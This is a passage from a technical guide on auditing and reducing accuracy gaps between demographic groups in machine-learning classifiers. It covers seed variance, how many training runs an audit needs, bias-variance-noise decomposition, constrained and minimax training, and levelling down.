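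The bank could also combine the classifiers by majority vote, but it should then test the vote itself, because the vote's gap can differ from the expected gap. Suppose each run has an 80 percent chance of being right about each member of group A, independently of the other runs. In group B, every run is right about the same 80 percent of members and wrong about the rest. If the groups are large, every run has a gap close to zero, so the procedure passes all the tests above. But a majority vote of 101 runs would be right about almost everyone in group A and only 80 percent of group B, a gap of about 20 points.

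### Deciding what should vary between runs

The auditor first decides which claim to test. If the claim is about a training procedure applied to one particular dataset, the runs should use the same data and vary the seed and every other random step. If it is about the procedure applied to new data from the same population, the runs must also vary the training data.

Varying the seed is not useful for some kinds of model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a regularised linear model repeatedly and found that its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 percentage points. Such a model has a single best solution for a given dataset, and training finds it from any starting point. The model's accuracy gap between groups can still change considerably when the data change.

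Few developers can afford to collect many new datasets, so the usual substitute is the bootstrap, which Chen and colleagues recommend when the training set is small. The auditor randomly draws records from the training data with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, trains a classifier on it, and repeats. Cooper and colleagues did this 101 times for each model and tested all 101 classifiers on the same held-out people. They then repeated the process with ten different splits into training and test data. The auditor must separate the test data from the training data before resampling, or copies of the same record could end up in both sets.

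A bootstrap sample contains only about 63 percent of the original records, and the rest are duplicates, so a classifier trained on it may be less accurate than one trained on the full data. The loss of accuracy could be larger for a small group than for a large one. If the original sample happened to include unusual members of a group, every bootstrap sample will also draw its members of that group from those same people.

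A run should include everything the developer does between receiving the data and deploying a classifier, such as choosing settings and the threshold. If the developer always trains ten networks and deploys the one that does best on validation data, those ten trainings make up one run. Sellam and colleagues trained in stages, building five pronoun programs on top of each of their 25 language models, and they recommend averaging within each language model first. Treating the 125 results as independent would overstate the evidence.

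The auditor, not the developer, should pick the seeds in advance. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) showed that a chosen data order could change a network's accuracy for each group within one pass through the training data, with little effect on overall performance. They point out that someone could use this to control a fairness gap.

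### How many runs

The five gaps of +6, −4, +5, −5 and −2 average zero, but five runs are very few. The estimated standard deviation, which divides by four instead of five because the mean comes from the same data, is

s = √(106 / 4) = 5.15 points

The standard error of the mean is 5.15 / √5 = 2.30 points. With only five runs, the multiplier for a 95 percent interval is 2.78, from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, instead of the usual 1.96. The margin is 2.78 × 2.30 = 6.4 points. The expected gap could plausibly be anywhere between −6.4 and +6.4 points, even before allowing for the test set's limited size.

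If the standard deviation stayed the same, a margin of two points would take 28 runs and a margin of one point about 105. Bootstrapping the five runs would give a margin of about 4.0 points, which is too small because the method is unreliable with so few observations.

An equivalence test on these runs uses the 90 percent interval, which is ±4.9 points. With a tolerance of five points, the procedure passes, even though three of its five classifiers had gaps of five points or more. The calculation is correct, but the test concerns only the expected gap. Assurance about the next classifier's gap requires a separate test.

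To show with 95 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of runs exceed a tolerance, an auditor needs 29 independent runs that all stay within it. To show the same for a limit of 5 percent, the auditor needs 59. The numbers are 29 and 59 because 0.90²⁹ and 0.95⁵⁹ are both just under 0.05.

Training a large model that many times may take too much compute. Ganesh and colleagues suggest estimating the spread from a single run by training one network for many epochs (passes through the data) and measuring how much the fairness score varies between epochs once overall performance has settled. In their experiments, this approximated the variation between separate runs well. But the networks were small, and the method doesn't capture variation from drawing new training data.

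### Separating noise in training from noise in the test

Every run should be tested on the same people. Otherwise, some of the differences between runs will come from differences between the people. The drawback is that anything unusual about a shared test set affects every run, so averaging more runs doesn't remove its effect.

To account for both kinds of noise, the auditor can calculate for each test person the share c of runs that predicted correctly. A group's mean accuracy is the average of its members' values of c. Let R be the number of runs, s the standard deviation of the gap between runs, n the number of test people in a group, and v the variance of c within that group. Then approximately

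SE² = s²/R + v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂

This slightly overstates the uncertainty because the last two terms also include a little of the randomness between runs. The variance v cannot exceed accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so the standard error formula for a single classifier gives an upper limit on the uncertainty due to the test set.

For the earlier test set of 5,000 and 400 people, with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.87, that limit is 1.73 points. With five runs, the training and test parts combine to √(2.30² + 1.73²) = 2.9 points. With 100 runs and the same spread, the training part would fall to 0.51, but the test part could still be 1.73, for a total of 1.8. At that point, the auditor would gain much more from testing additional people in the smaller group than from adding more runs.

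Sellam and colleagues offer a bootstrap that serves the same purpose, provided there are enough runs. It resamples the seeds and the test examples together, recalculates the mean each time, and uses the spread of the results as the margin of error. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT. Resampling both gave a p-value of 0.132, so the difference was not significant. Resampling only the test examples gave 0.053. Resampling only the seeds, which treats the test examples as fixed, gave 0.005 and would have led an analyst to report a clear improvement.

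A small test set also makes the runs look more different than they are. Two classifiers can be equally accurate for a population while making mistakes about different people, and in a small sample those differences don't fully cancel. Jordan proves that the variance measured on a test set is on average at least as large as the true variance, and gives a correction. For one group's accuracy, and leaving out a factor that is close to 1 for large groups, it is

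true variance between runs = measured variance − (sum of c(1 − c) over the group's members) / n²

Suppose a group has 400 test members, and all runs agree on 300 of them and split evenly on the other 100. The term to subtract is then 100 × 0.25 / 400², which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.25 points. If the group's measured accuracy has a standard deviation of two points between runs, the true standard deviation is about 1.6 points. For the accuracy gap, the auditor subtracts both groups' terms. With few runs, the auditor must also multiply c(1 − c) by R/(R − 1).

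The correction can be large. Jordan trained 60,000 networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, changing only the random seed. Their accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, but he estimates that the standard deviation of their true accuracy was only 0.033 points. The quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test set were on average just 0.02 points more accurate than the rest on the other half. Similarly, a developer who retrains until the measured accuracy gap between groups is small may have picked a classifier whose gap is small only on that test set, and should check it on new people.

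Jordan found two exceptions, where different seeds did produce better and worse models. One was unstable training. When he adapted the larger version of BERT to a new task, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.24 points on the test set and 2.08 after the correction. For the smaller version, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. The other was test data that differed systematically from the training data, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. He did not compare groups of people, but a group that is rare in the training data could plausibly resemble the second exception.

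### How much retraining changes measured gaps

In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, the first study of its kind, Qian, Pham and colleagues kept the random seed fixed. They trained 27 image-recognition systems 16 times each, with the same data, data order and starting weights. The runs differed only because of the software, for instance in the order in which parallel processors added rounded numbers. For one system, the demographic parity gap still ranged from 27.3 to 39.9 percent across runs.

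Another system had a bias score of 17.9 percent in one run and 20.4 percent in the next, so only the second run exceeded a 20 percent threshold that had been used in an American court case. Qian and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from 2016 to 2020 and found that only 34.4 percent had used more than one training run. The differences between runs given here are the largest among many systems and measures, so they don't show how much runs usually differ.

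To find which source of randomness matters most, Ganesh and colleagues trained a small network to predict income from census data 50 times with all sources varying, 50 with only the starting weights varying, and 50 with only the data order varying. Their fairness measure averaged the differences between men and women in true and false positive rates. It varied about as much when only the data order changed as when everything did, and far less when only the starting weights changed. Overall performance varied much less than the fairness measure. They attribute the measure's instability to under-represented groups, because predictions for these groups change more easily during training.

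Data order may not always be the main cause of disagreement between runs. Jordan lists earlier studies with conflicting conclusions, including one that found starting weights mattered more. Another found that changing a single bit in the starting weights produced as much disagreement as changing everything. An auditor has little reason to guess which source matters most, since varying them all is just as easy.

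The most direct comparison between training noise and test noise comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model on 460 hours of audiobooks with six random seeds, starting from the same weights each time. They measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong, for speakers of different ethnicities. Black speakers had the highest error rate. Their rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six seeds, which is 2.7 times the width of the 95 percent interval for a single run (1.76 points), the uncertainty a typical paper would report.

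That ratio compares the range of six results with the full width of an interval, and the two measure spread differently. Six results from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while a 95 percent interval spans 3.9 standard errors. When both are converted to standard deviations, the training noise is about four times the test noise. But the estimate of test noise may be too low, because the dataset doesn't identify speakers and the interval therefore can't account for repeated recordings of one person.

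On held-out audiobook recordings, the six seeds' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other, but on recordings from volunteers they differed by up to 8.57 points. The seed that did best on audiobooks did worst on the volunteer recordings. A developer who checked only data like the training data would have seen almost no difference between the six. A small test set does not explain the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded a test set of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for a single run shrank by a factor of nine, while the standard deviation between seeds hardly changed. These results fit Jordan's finding that seeds matter when the test data differ from the training data.

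Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the model compresses sound, to compare the seed's effect with that of a design choice. In a balanced set of nine runs, the seed accounted for 85.3 percent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression accounted for 8.3 percent. But they had decided in advance to keep this as their main measure only if the seed's effect was large enough, which favours a striking result. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for about 90 percent of the variation. With a larger and more varied training set of 960 hours, the seed mattered more than compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23.

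They derive a practical rule from the 460-hour runs. Their measure is the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. If two systems have one run each, their values must differ by more than 0.30 before the difference exceeds what seeds alone could produce. They acknowledge that this estimate is based on six runs. With that few, and assuming a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one. Other developers should measure the spread for their own system instead of using the 0.30 threshold.

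Some procedures give nearly the same results whatever the random seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes a test of a fairness correction applied to an early warning system, using 20 different seeds. For gender and residency, every group's results were the same each time. For age, the only change was in a group of 778 people whose age was unknown, and their false positive rate varied by no more than 0.005. In the residency test, the correction changed 706 predictions in every run, all for international people. The correction chooses which group to adjust by counting each group's members, and the seed can't change those counts. A different sample could, so identical results across seeds don't guarantee the same results on new data.

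### Stable averages and arbitrary predictions

Cooper and colleagues studied how retraining affects individuals. They define self-consistency as the probability that two classifiers, trained by the same process on different samples, make the same prediction for a person. It is 1 if all classifiers agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. A value of 0.7 means about 82 percent of them make the same prediction.

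They trained random forests on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. About half of the test subjects had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, which means their predictions depended on which sample the developer had. Yet the average disparities between racial groups were small. On the Adult income data, most predictions were much more stable, but predictions for men were noticeably less stable than predictions for women.

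Cooper and colleagues conclude that, after accounting for this arbitrariness, most of the standard benchmarks are close to fair even before anyone applies a fairness method. The Adult data are one of two exceptions. Their conclusion is about expected gaps, because they averaged each group's error rates over 101 classifiers before subtracting, and gaps in opposite directions cancelled. They report that the individual models had "radically different group-specific error rates", so the average doesn't help a defendant whom a court assesses with one model. The finding still matters to researchers who want to show that a fairness method works, because a gap in one untreated model may be an accident of training.

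Their conclusion also seems safer for overall accuracy than for equalised odds. They report false negative rates on the Adult data of 11.6 percent for men and 5.3 percent for women, with an overall error rate of about 17 percent. If these were ordinary false negative rates, the false positive rate would have to be about 19 percent, which is implausibly high for a forest trained on data where three quarters of the labels are negative. The figures make more sense as shares of everyone in the group. If the same is true of their COMPAS results, the reported rates of 14.7 percent for non-white and 12.6 percent for white defendants would correspond to false positive rates of very roughly 30 and 21 percent. Accuracy would be unaffected, because it already counts errors as a share of the whole group.

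Their remedy is to take a vote among the 101 classifiers and make no prediction when self-consistency is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.75, for example, requires about 85 percent of the classifiers to agree. On the Adult data, the method reduced the error rate from 17 to 8 percent among the people who still got a prediction, while the rate would have been close to 40 percent among those who did not. But it withheld predictions from men more often than from women, and with the COMPAS forests it would have withheld almost half of all predictions.

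When a system can abstain, an accuracy gap measured only on the people it classifies leaves out those who are hardest to classify. A firm could close its gap by abstaining on the difficult cases in one group. A test of such a system should therefore report how often it abstains in each group and how accurate the human decisions in those cases are.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports less alarming results for a prison risk tool that has been in use for more than 15 years. Many models had similar accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups, but they agreed about individuals much more often than in the theoretical worst case. Where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of them assigns. This spares inmates from an unlucky choice of model, but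 it can only change predictions of reoffending into predictions of success, so it misses at least as many people who go on to reoffend as any one of the models would.

### The fitted model, the procedure and the data

Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026), in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness*, separate two questions that a confidence interval might be used to answer. The first is about a particular fitted model, and the only uncertainty comes from the people in the test set. The second is about the process that generates the data, and whether decisions based on the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome would differ between groups. They recommend the second question to organisations that update their models often or want to know which inputs to collect.

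Mixing up the questions can lead to errors in both directions. In a simulation with no true difference between two groups, Rudoler and colleagues trained models on 1,000 independent datasets for each sample size and tested each model on 50 others. Models trained on little data often picked up a difference that existed only in their sample. An interval based on one such model was about right for that model but often missed the true population difference of zero. A larger test set could make this worse, because it narrowed the interval around the model's accidental gap.

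The opposite error is to add training uncertainty to an audit of a deployed model. Rudoler and colleagues cite Huang and Hooker's finding that calculating variance the wrong way can hide discrimination by a fixed pricing algorithm. If a classifier in use is reliably five percentage points less accurate for one group, its owner can't excuse the gap by showing that a different random seed would have reversed it.

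Accuracy equality in expectation answers neither question. It depends on the learning algorithm and the amount of training data, as Rudoler and colleagues point out about Chen and colleagues' measure. A simple algorithm may fit one group badly, so that every run tends to produce an accuracy gap, even if the best possible predictor would be equally accurate for both groups. Rudoler and colleagues' method avoids retraining by estimating the true relationship directly and correcting for errors in the estimate. So far it covers demographic parity and equal true positive rates, but not accuracy, so a developer who wants to know the expected accuracy gap still has to train the classifier repeatedly.

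## Finding the cause of an accuracy gap and reducing it

Two classifiers with the same accuracy gap may need different treatment. More examples with the same inputs would help if a classifier does badly for a group because the developer had few examples of its members, but not if those inputs carry little information about the group's outcomes.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues split each group's expected error, averaged over training sets, into noise, bias and variance. For people with the same inputs, the best possible prediction is the more likely label. Noise, N, is how often that prediction is wrong. Bias is 1 if most training runs give a different prediction from the best one, and 0 otherwise. Variance is the share of runs that disagree with the majority.

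Let q be the share of runs that make the best prediction. Then

expected error = q × N + (1 − q) × (1 − N) = (2q − 1) × N + bias ± variance

The sign before the variance is plus if most runs make the best prediction and minus if most do not. Take people whose label is positive 90 percent of the time, so that N = 0.10:

| Runs that predict "positive" | Noise term | Bias | Variance term | Expected error |
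|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0 | +0.30 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.04 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.66 |
| 0% | −0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |

Variance usually adds errors. In the third row, however, the majority of runs are wrong, so any run that disagrees with them makes the best prediction. The error is 0.66, but would be 0.90 if all the runs agreed. Making training more stable can therefore hurt some people. A majority vote over many runs would cut the error in the second row to 0.10 but raise it in the third row to 0.90. If one group has more members like those in the third row, voting could widen the accuracy gap.

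A group's error is the sum of its average bias, variance and noise, so the expected gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts. A difference in bias suggests that the model is too rigid to fit both groups, as when a straight line fits one group's data well and the other's badly. A more flexible model may help. A difference in variance often means that a flexible model had too few examples of one group, or that the group's members are more varied. Reducing a difference in noise requires measuring new features, because changing the model or adding examples doesn't affect it.

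Chen and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that if noise differs between two groups, a model can be equally accurate for them in expectation only if it uses additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible classifier. That classifier has no bias or variance, so its accuracy gap equals the difference in noise. Any classifier that closes the gap with the same inputs must be less accurate than the best possible one for at least one group.

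Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 0.12 in group A and 0.14 in group B, and the lowest attainable error rates are 0.10 and 0.05. An auditor who sees only today's gap would call group B slightly worse served. Better training can remove at most 0.02 of error in group A, but 0.09 in group B:

| | Error in A | Error in B | Accuracy gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.12 | 0.14 | +2 points |
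| Two sevenths of the avoidable error removed | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0 |
| All the avoidable error removed | 0.10 | 0.05 | −5 points |

Accuracy improves for both groups throughout, but the gap closes and then reopens in the other direction, wider than before. A developer who stopped at the second row to pass a test of equal accuracy would deny both groups further improvements. The lowest error rate the two groups can share is 0.10. Equalizing at that rate would make group B five percentage points less accurate than it could be and would not help group A.

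### Estimating the three parts

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. The developer trains models on bootstrap samples and counts how often their predictions differ for members of each group. Noise and bias are much harder to separate because nobody knows the best possible prediction. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing two models, reasoning that noise is the same for both and cancels. That holds for squared error, but for ordinary error rates the noise is multiplied by 2q − 1, which depends on the learning algorithm. The noise terms then cancel only if both algorithms make the best prediction equally often where the labels are noisy.

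Their 2018 experiments show that noise estimates can be uncertain. On the Adult income data, a method based on each person's nearest neighbours estimated the noise at 0.10 to 0.19 for men and 0.04 to 0.07 for women. If that is right, noise could account for most or all of the accuracy gap. But a second method put the men's noise at no more than 0.040, which contradicts the first. A third gave upper limits of 0.29 for men and 0.13 for women, but the women's limit is uninformative because predicting a low income for every woman is wrong for only 11 percent of them. All three methods gave men the higher figure, so they are better evidence that the noise is higher for men than of how large the difference is.

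Learning curves are a more practical tool. The developer trains on subsets of different sizes and fits a curve to each group's error:

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples from the group, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, which comes from noise and any model bias that more data cannot remove. If β is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the avoidable part of the error. If all of group B's avoidable error in the earlier example came from a shortage of data, quadrupling its examples would cut its error from 0.14 to 0.095. Estimates of δ are often unreliable because the first term dominates at the sample sizes available in practice.

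With random forests on the Adult data, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. The fitted curves implied that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 0.04 in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates. The gaps on the full data were already 0.06 and 0.08, so adding more records of the same kind would do little to reduce them. Closing the false negative gap could also widen the accuracy gap. Women had the higher false negative rate but the more accurate predictions overall, so correctly identifying more high-earning women would raise women's accuracy further above men's.

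Chen and colleagues also looked for the kinds of patients among whom error rates differed most between groups. They predicted deaths in hospital from the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients and used a topic model to sort the notes into 50 topics. Error rates across five ethnic groups ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 among cancer patients and from 0.05 to 0.20 among cardiac patients. A hospital deciding what else to record could start with patients like these. But some of the range is probably due to chance, because only about 570 of the patients were Asian, spread over 50 topics, and Chen and colleagues picked topics with large differences as examples.

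For large neural networks, diagnosis can start with the training data. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that such networks often classify nearly every training image correctly. Every group then has almost no training error, and the accuracy gap appears only on new images. They conclude that the gap is almost entirely a difference in variance. They set noise to zero because each image has only one recorded label, so "variance" here also includes mistakes caused by wrong labels, which more images may not fix.

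### More data and better inputs

Collecting data is the obvious first remedy when variance or noise is the cause, because it can help one group without harming the other, and the finished classifier doesn't need anyone's group as an input. In a test on book reviews, Chen and colleagues found larger errors for books by women than for books by men, and their curves suggested that more reviews from the less represented gender might eliminate the difference.

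Zietlow and colleagues recommend repeatedly finding the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out data and gathering more examples of it. They also tested a substitute for gathering new data, which was to create synthetic images by blending similar real ones from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With 160,000 training images and four groups, defined by sex and by the label to be predicted, the lowest group accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 percent. With 10,000 images and only two groups, male and not male, the lowest group accuracy and overall accuracy both rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points. But the difference in true positive rates between the two groups grew from 23 to 25 points, so a team that looked only at that difference would have rejected the method even though it slightly improved accuracy for the worse-off group.

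Only new inputs can reduce noise without sacrificing accuracy. On the Adult data, the classifier missed 41 percent of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs but only 16 percent of high-earning men in those jobs. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing these jobs into finer categories. Collecting new inputs costs money and raises privacy concerns, so an organisation should use a pilot sample to check that a new question helps before asking everyone.

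Training a separate model for each group can increase errors. Chen and colleagues found higher error rates for both groups when they tried it, because neither model could learn from the other group's records.

### Training with a constraint

A developer who can't get better data can make equal accuracy a condition of training. Agarwal and colleagues minimise overall error subject to limits on the differences between groups. They do not write out the constraint for equal accuracy, which for every group a is

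|error in group a − overall error| ≤ ε

The method attaches a price λₐ to each group's departure from the overall error. The price is positive when the group's error is too high and negative when it is too low. With pₐ for the group's share of the training data, a little algebra shows that every mistake about a member of group a then costs

wₐ = 1 + λₐ/pₐ − (sum of all the prices)

The constraint therefore amounts to one weight per group, and the weights average 1 across the training data. Training goes as follows:

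1. Train a classifier with a weight of 1 for everyone.
2. Compare each group's error with the overall error.
3. Raise the prices of the limits that the classifier exceeds, and recompute the weights.
4. Train another classifier with the new weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and stop when neither new prices nor a new classifier could improve much on the average of the rounds so far.
6. For each new case, pick one of the trained classifiers at random and use its prediction.

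Suppose group A makes up 80 percent of the data and group B 20 percent. A penalty of 0.2 on group B's error gives weights of 0.8 for A and 1.8 for B.

The method works with any training program that accepts such costs, and it needs group membership only during training. If the program always finds the best classifier for the given costs, the result has nearly the lowest error that the constraint allows. With two groups, a simpler version avoids random predictions by trying a range of weights for one group, which fixes the other group's weight, and choosing among the resulting classifiers. Agarwal and colleagues tested demographic parity and equalised odds, but not equal accuracy, on four datasets. They removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on a Dutch census.

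The weights also show when the method has started levelling down. If the penalty on group B's error rises to 1.5, the weights become 7 for B and −0.5 for A. The negative weight means that the method rewards mistakes about group A, which it does by reversing the labels of A's training examples. A developer should check the weights and treat a negative one as a reason to stop.

A second weakness is that the method uses the training data to check whether the limits are met. If a neural network classifies every training image correctly, all groups have zero training error and the weights stay at 1, however large the accuracy gap is on new images.

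### Smooth substitutes for accuracy

Neural networks learn by making many small adjustments, each of which must slightly change the quantity they optimise. Accuracy is a poor target because it stays the same until a prediction flips and then jumps. Developers therefore often replace the count of correct predictions with a surrogate, a smooth function of how far each person's score lies from the decision boundary.

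Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that a model can satisfy the surrogate constraint perfectly and still miss the real target. They worked this out for demographic parity, but the same thing can happen with equal accuracy. Give each person a margin, which is the distance from the boundary, counted as positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. Suppose a constraint requires the average margin to be equal in two groups of 100:

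| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 90, each with margin 1 | 60, each with margin 2 |
| Wrong predictions | 10, each with margin −1 | 40, each with margin −1 |
| Average margin | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The constraint holds exactly, but the accuracy gap is 30 points. The 60 people in group 2 who are far from the boundary make up for the many wrong predictions. Yao and colleagues identify such distant points as the main problem with surrogates that can grow without limit. These surrogates also give less stable results.

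They recommend S-shaped functions that stay between 0 and 1. The standard one, the sigmoid, gives averages of 0.68 and 0.64 in the example, so it shows a gap of about 5 points when the real gap is 30. A curve five times as steep gives 0.89 and 0.60, which is nearly right. But a steep curve is almost flat away from the boundary, so most people's scores have little effect on training. Whatever surrogate a developer uses, they need to measure the real accuracies on held-out data to tell whether the constraint worked.

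### Changing predictions afterwards

An organisation that buys a classifier often cannot retrain it, but it may be able to adjust the predictions, for instance by giving each group its own threshold. This takes little effort and needs no access to the model. However, the organisation must use each person's group when it makes the decision, which the law may forbid in areas such as credit and insurance.

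Separate thresholds can help if the common threshold suited one group badly. But if each group already has its most accurate threshold, changing the thresholds further can only make predictions less accurate.

The college study *Fairness Theatre* counted how many predictions such corrections change. It applied six of them to a system that predicts which students will complete their programmes, and tested them on 42,138 students. One correction, called Bias Mitigation, changed 86 predictions when it adjusted for age, 706 for residency and none for gender. A dashboard could therefore show that the college had applied a gender correction even though no student's prediction had changed.

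The 706 changes were harmful. The correction favours the smaller group, so it predicted success for more international students, even though the system already did so for 92 percent of them and only 76 percent of domestic students. The published rates imply that about four fifths of the changes replaced a correct warning with a wrong prediction of success. Accuracy fell from about 0.90 to 0.87 for international students and stayed at 0.80 for domestic students. The accuracy gap therefore shrank from roughly ten points to seven, which would look like progress to an auditor who checked only the gap.

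When the researchers set the correction to favour the group with the lower rate of predicted success instead, it changed no predictions. They use the term "fairness theatre" only for corrections that improve the metrics without reducing the burden of errors, and treat changing almost nothing as a separate failure. Reporting how many predictions changed in each group, and how many of those changes were right, would reveal both problems.

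### Retraining many times and choosing

Since retraining can change the accuracy gap, a developer can train many models and keep the one with the smallest gap among those that are accurate enough. This requires no new method, and no group information when the model is used to make decisions. It can also help a firm show an American court that it looked for a less discriminatory alternative. It is hard to know when to stop training models, because the next one might always be better.

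Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, provide a stopping rule. The expected benefit of one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. A gap cannot fall below zero, so the improvement is at most u, the smallest gap found so far. After t models, with t greater than 1, the chance of beating the best is at most

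1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

This limit holds for every t at once with probability 1 − δ, so the developer may look at the results after each model and decide whether to go on. The search ends when u times this limit falls below the cost of training one model divided by the value of removing a whole unit of gap. With δ = 0.05 and a best gap of 0.02, the figures are:

| Models trained | Limit on the chance that the next is better | Limit on the expected benefit |
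|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.0088 |
| 60 | 0.11 | 0.0023 |
| 160 | 0.05 | 0.0010 |

A developer who would train another model only for an expected benefit of at least a tenth of a percentage point can stop after about 160 models. This rule is cautious because it has to hold even after an unlucky start. Before any results are in, the 61st of 61 models has only a 1 in 61 chance of being the best.

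Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets, each with only 3,000 records, using three standard kinds of model. After about 60 models, the true benefit of training another was only hundredths of a percentage point in every case, and sometimes it was tiny after fewer than ten. The rule often ran for tens of models longer than necessary. They measured gaps in selection rates, which varied by about 20 points between models, while overall accuracy varied by less than five. The mathematics applies to any measure between 0 and 1, including an absolute accuracy gap, but the figure of 60 may not hold for accuracy gaps.

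The guarantee covers only the benefit of searching further, so the developer still has to check the chosen model's gap on new people. The search also works only if the gap differs between runs. If every run has the same gap because one group's outcomes are noisier, choosing a different run won't remove it. The minimum accuracy should apply to each group separately, or the search may pick a model that is unusually bad for the better-served group.

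### Levelling down in practice

Many fairness methods close gaps by making predictions worse. On CelebA, Zietlow and colleagues compared established methods, including oversampling, adversarial training and penalties for unequal error rates, with the same kinds of network trained normally. Averaged over 13 labels, every established method lowered accuracy for both groups. Only their own approach, which uses synthetic images, raised accuracy for the group with the less accurate predictions. The established methods still improved the usual fairness scores, but random guessing would also do well on those scores.

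This goes beyond ordinary levelling down, in which only the better-served group loses accuracy. It is also easy to miss when a paper reports only overall accuracy and a fairness gap, because the results will show a small drop in accuracy and a narrower gap. Readers may assume that the disadvantaged group gained accuracy while the other group lost it, but they can confirm this only if the paper reports each group's accuracy separately.

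*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) describes similar damage from adjusting thresholds to meet equalised odds. Overall accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-off group both fell by 13.3 percentage points. Part of the drop came from moving the thresholds away from the more common label. When the two labels counted equally, overall accuracy fell by 5.7 points and the worst-off group's by 3.2.

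Levelling down also occurs in systems other than classifiers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to make ad audiences more balanced. The system improved the settlement's metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement had set no minimum for the total number of ads shown, and the evaluation recommends that future rules address levelling down explicitly.

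### Minimising the highest group error

The main alternative to equal accuracy is minimax error, the Rawlsian designer's aim of making the highest group error as small as possible. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, explain why no group is better off with equal errors. If a model gives every group an error of 0.20, a minimax model from the same family has a highest group error of at most 0.20, so no group does worse under it and some may do better. In the earlier example, with attainable errors of 0.10 and 0.05, minimax keeps both, while equality requires raising the second to 0.10.

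With two groups, minimax and equality often agree, because when lowering one group's error means raising the other's, the minimax solution usually lies where the two errors are equal. They differ when the worse-off group's error can't be lowered any further, which is exactly when equality requires levelling down, or raising the better-off group's error without lowering the other's.

The training method resembles the one with constraints. It starts with each group weighted by its share of the data, trains a model, and multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's error. It repeats the training and reweighting, then makes each prediction with a model picked at random from all the rounds. The weights never become negative, so the method never rewards mistakes. With four groups, about 280 rounds bring the highest error within 0.05 of the optimum, and about 7,000 bring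 it within 0.01. These guarantees assume that each round finds the best model for its weights, which is realistic for linear regression but not for classification.

On the COMPAS records, with groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax model of Diana and colleagues had a highest group error of about 0.325 and a lowest of about 0.295. The constrained method of Agarwal and colleagues, set to equalise errors, gave every group an error between 0.38 and 0.39, so it predicted less accurately for every group, including those that were already worst off. This comparison somewhat overstates how much equality itself raises error, because a developer could in principle take the minimax model and flip a few predictions in the better-served groups until every group had an error of 0.325. The increase beyond 0.325 came from the model family and the training method. All these errors were measured on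 the training data, not on new people.

Minimax would raise one group's error from 0.05 to 0.20 if that lowered another's from 0.300 to 0.299. Diana and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. An organisation that has promised a minimum accuracy for each group can use this version directly. With more than two groups, several models may have the same highest group error but very different errors for the others. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) chooses among them by minimising the second-highest error, then the third, and so on.

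Flexible models cause the same problem for minimax training as for constraints. *OxonFair* (2024), which describes a fairness toolkit, points out that if a model already fits the training data almost perfectly, no group has clearly worse accuracy, so minimax training gives the same result as ordinary training. The toolkit can instead adjust a classifier to maximise the lowest accuracy of any group, which has to be measured on held-out data.

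## Judging a system that retrains while its users come and go

Every remedy in the previous section assumes that the classifier's users stay the same. When a service retrains on its current users, the classifier's accuracy affects which users stay, and therefore what data the next classifier is trained on.

### How accuracy changes the mix of users

Saig and Rosenfeld model this loop with evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study natural selection. In their model, groups that get more accurate predictions grow relative to the others. Only the groups' shares of the user population change, while the relation between inputs and labels within each group stays fixed.

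A group's fitness is its accuracy at the current population state p, averaged over the classifiers that the algorithm A may return:

F_k(p) = mean of acc_k(h) over h drawn from A(p)

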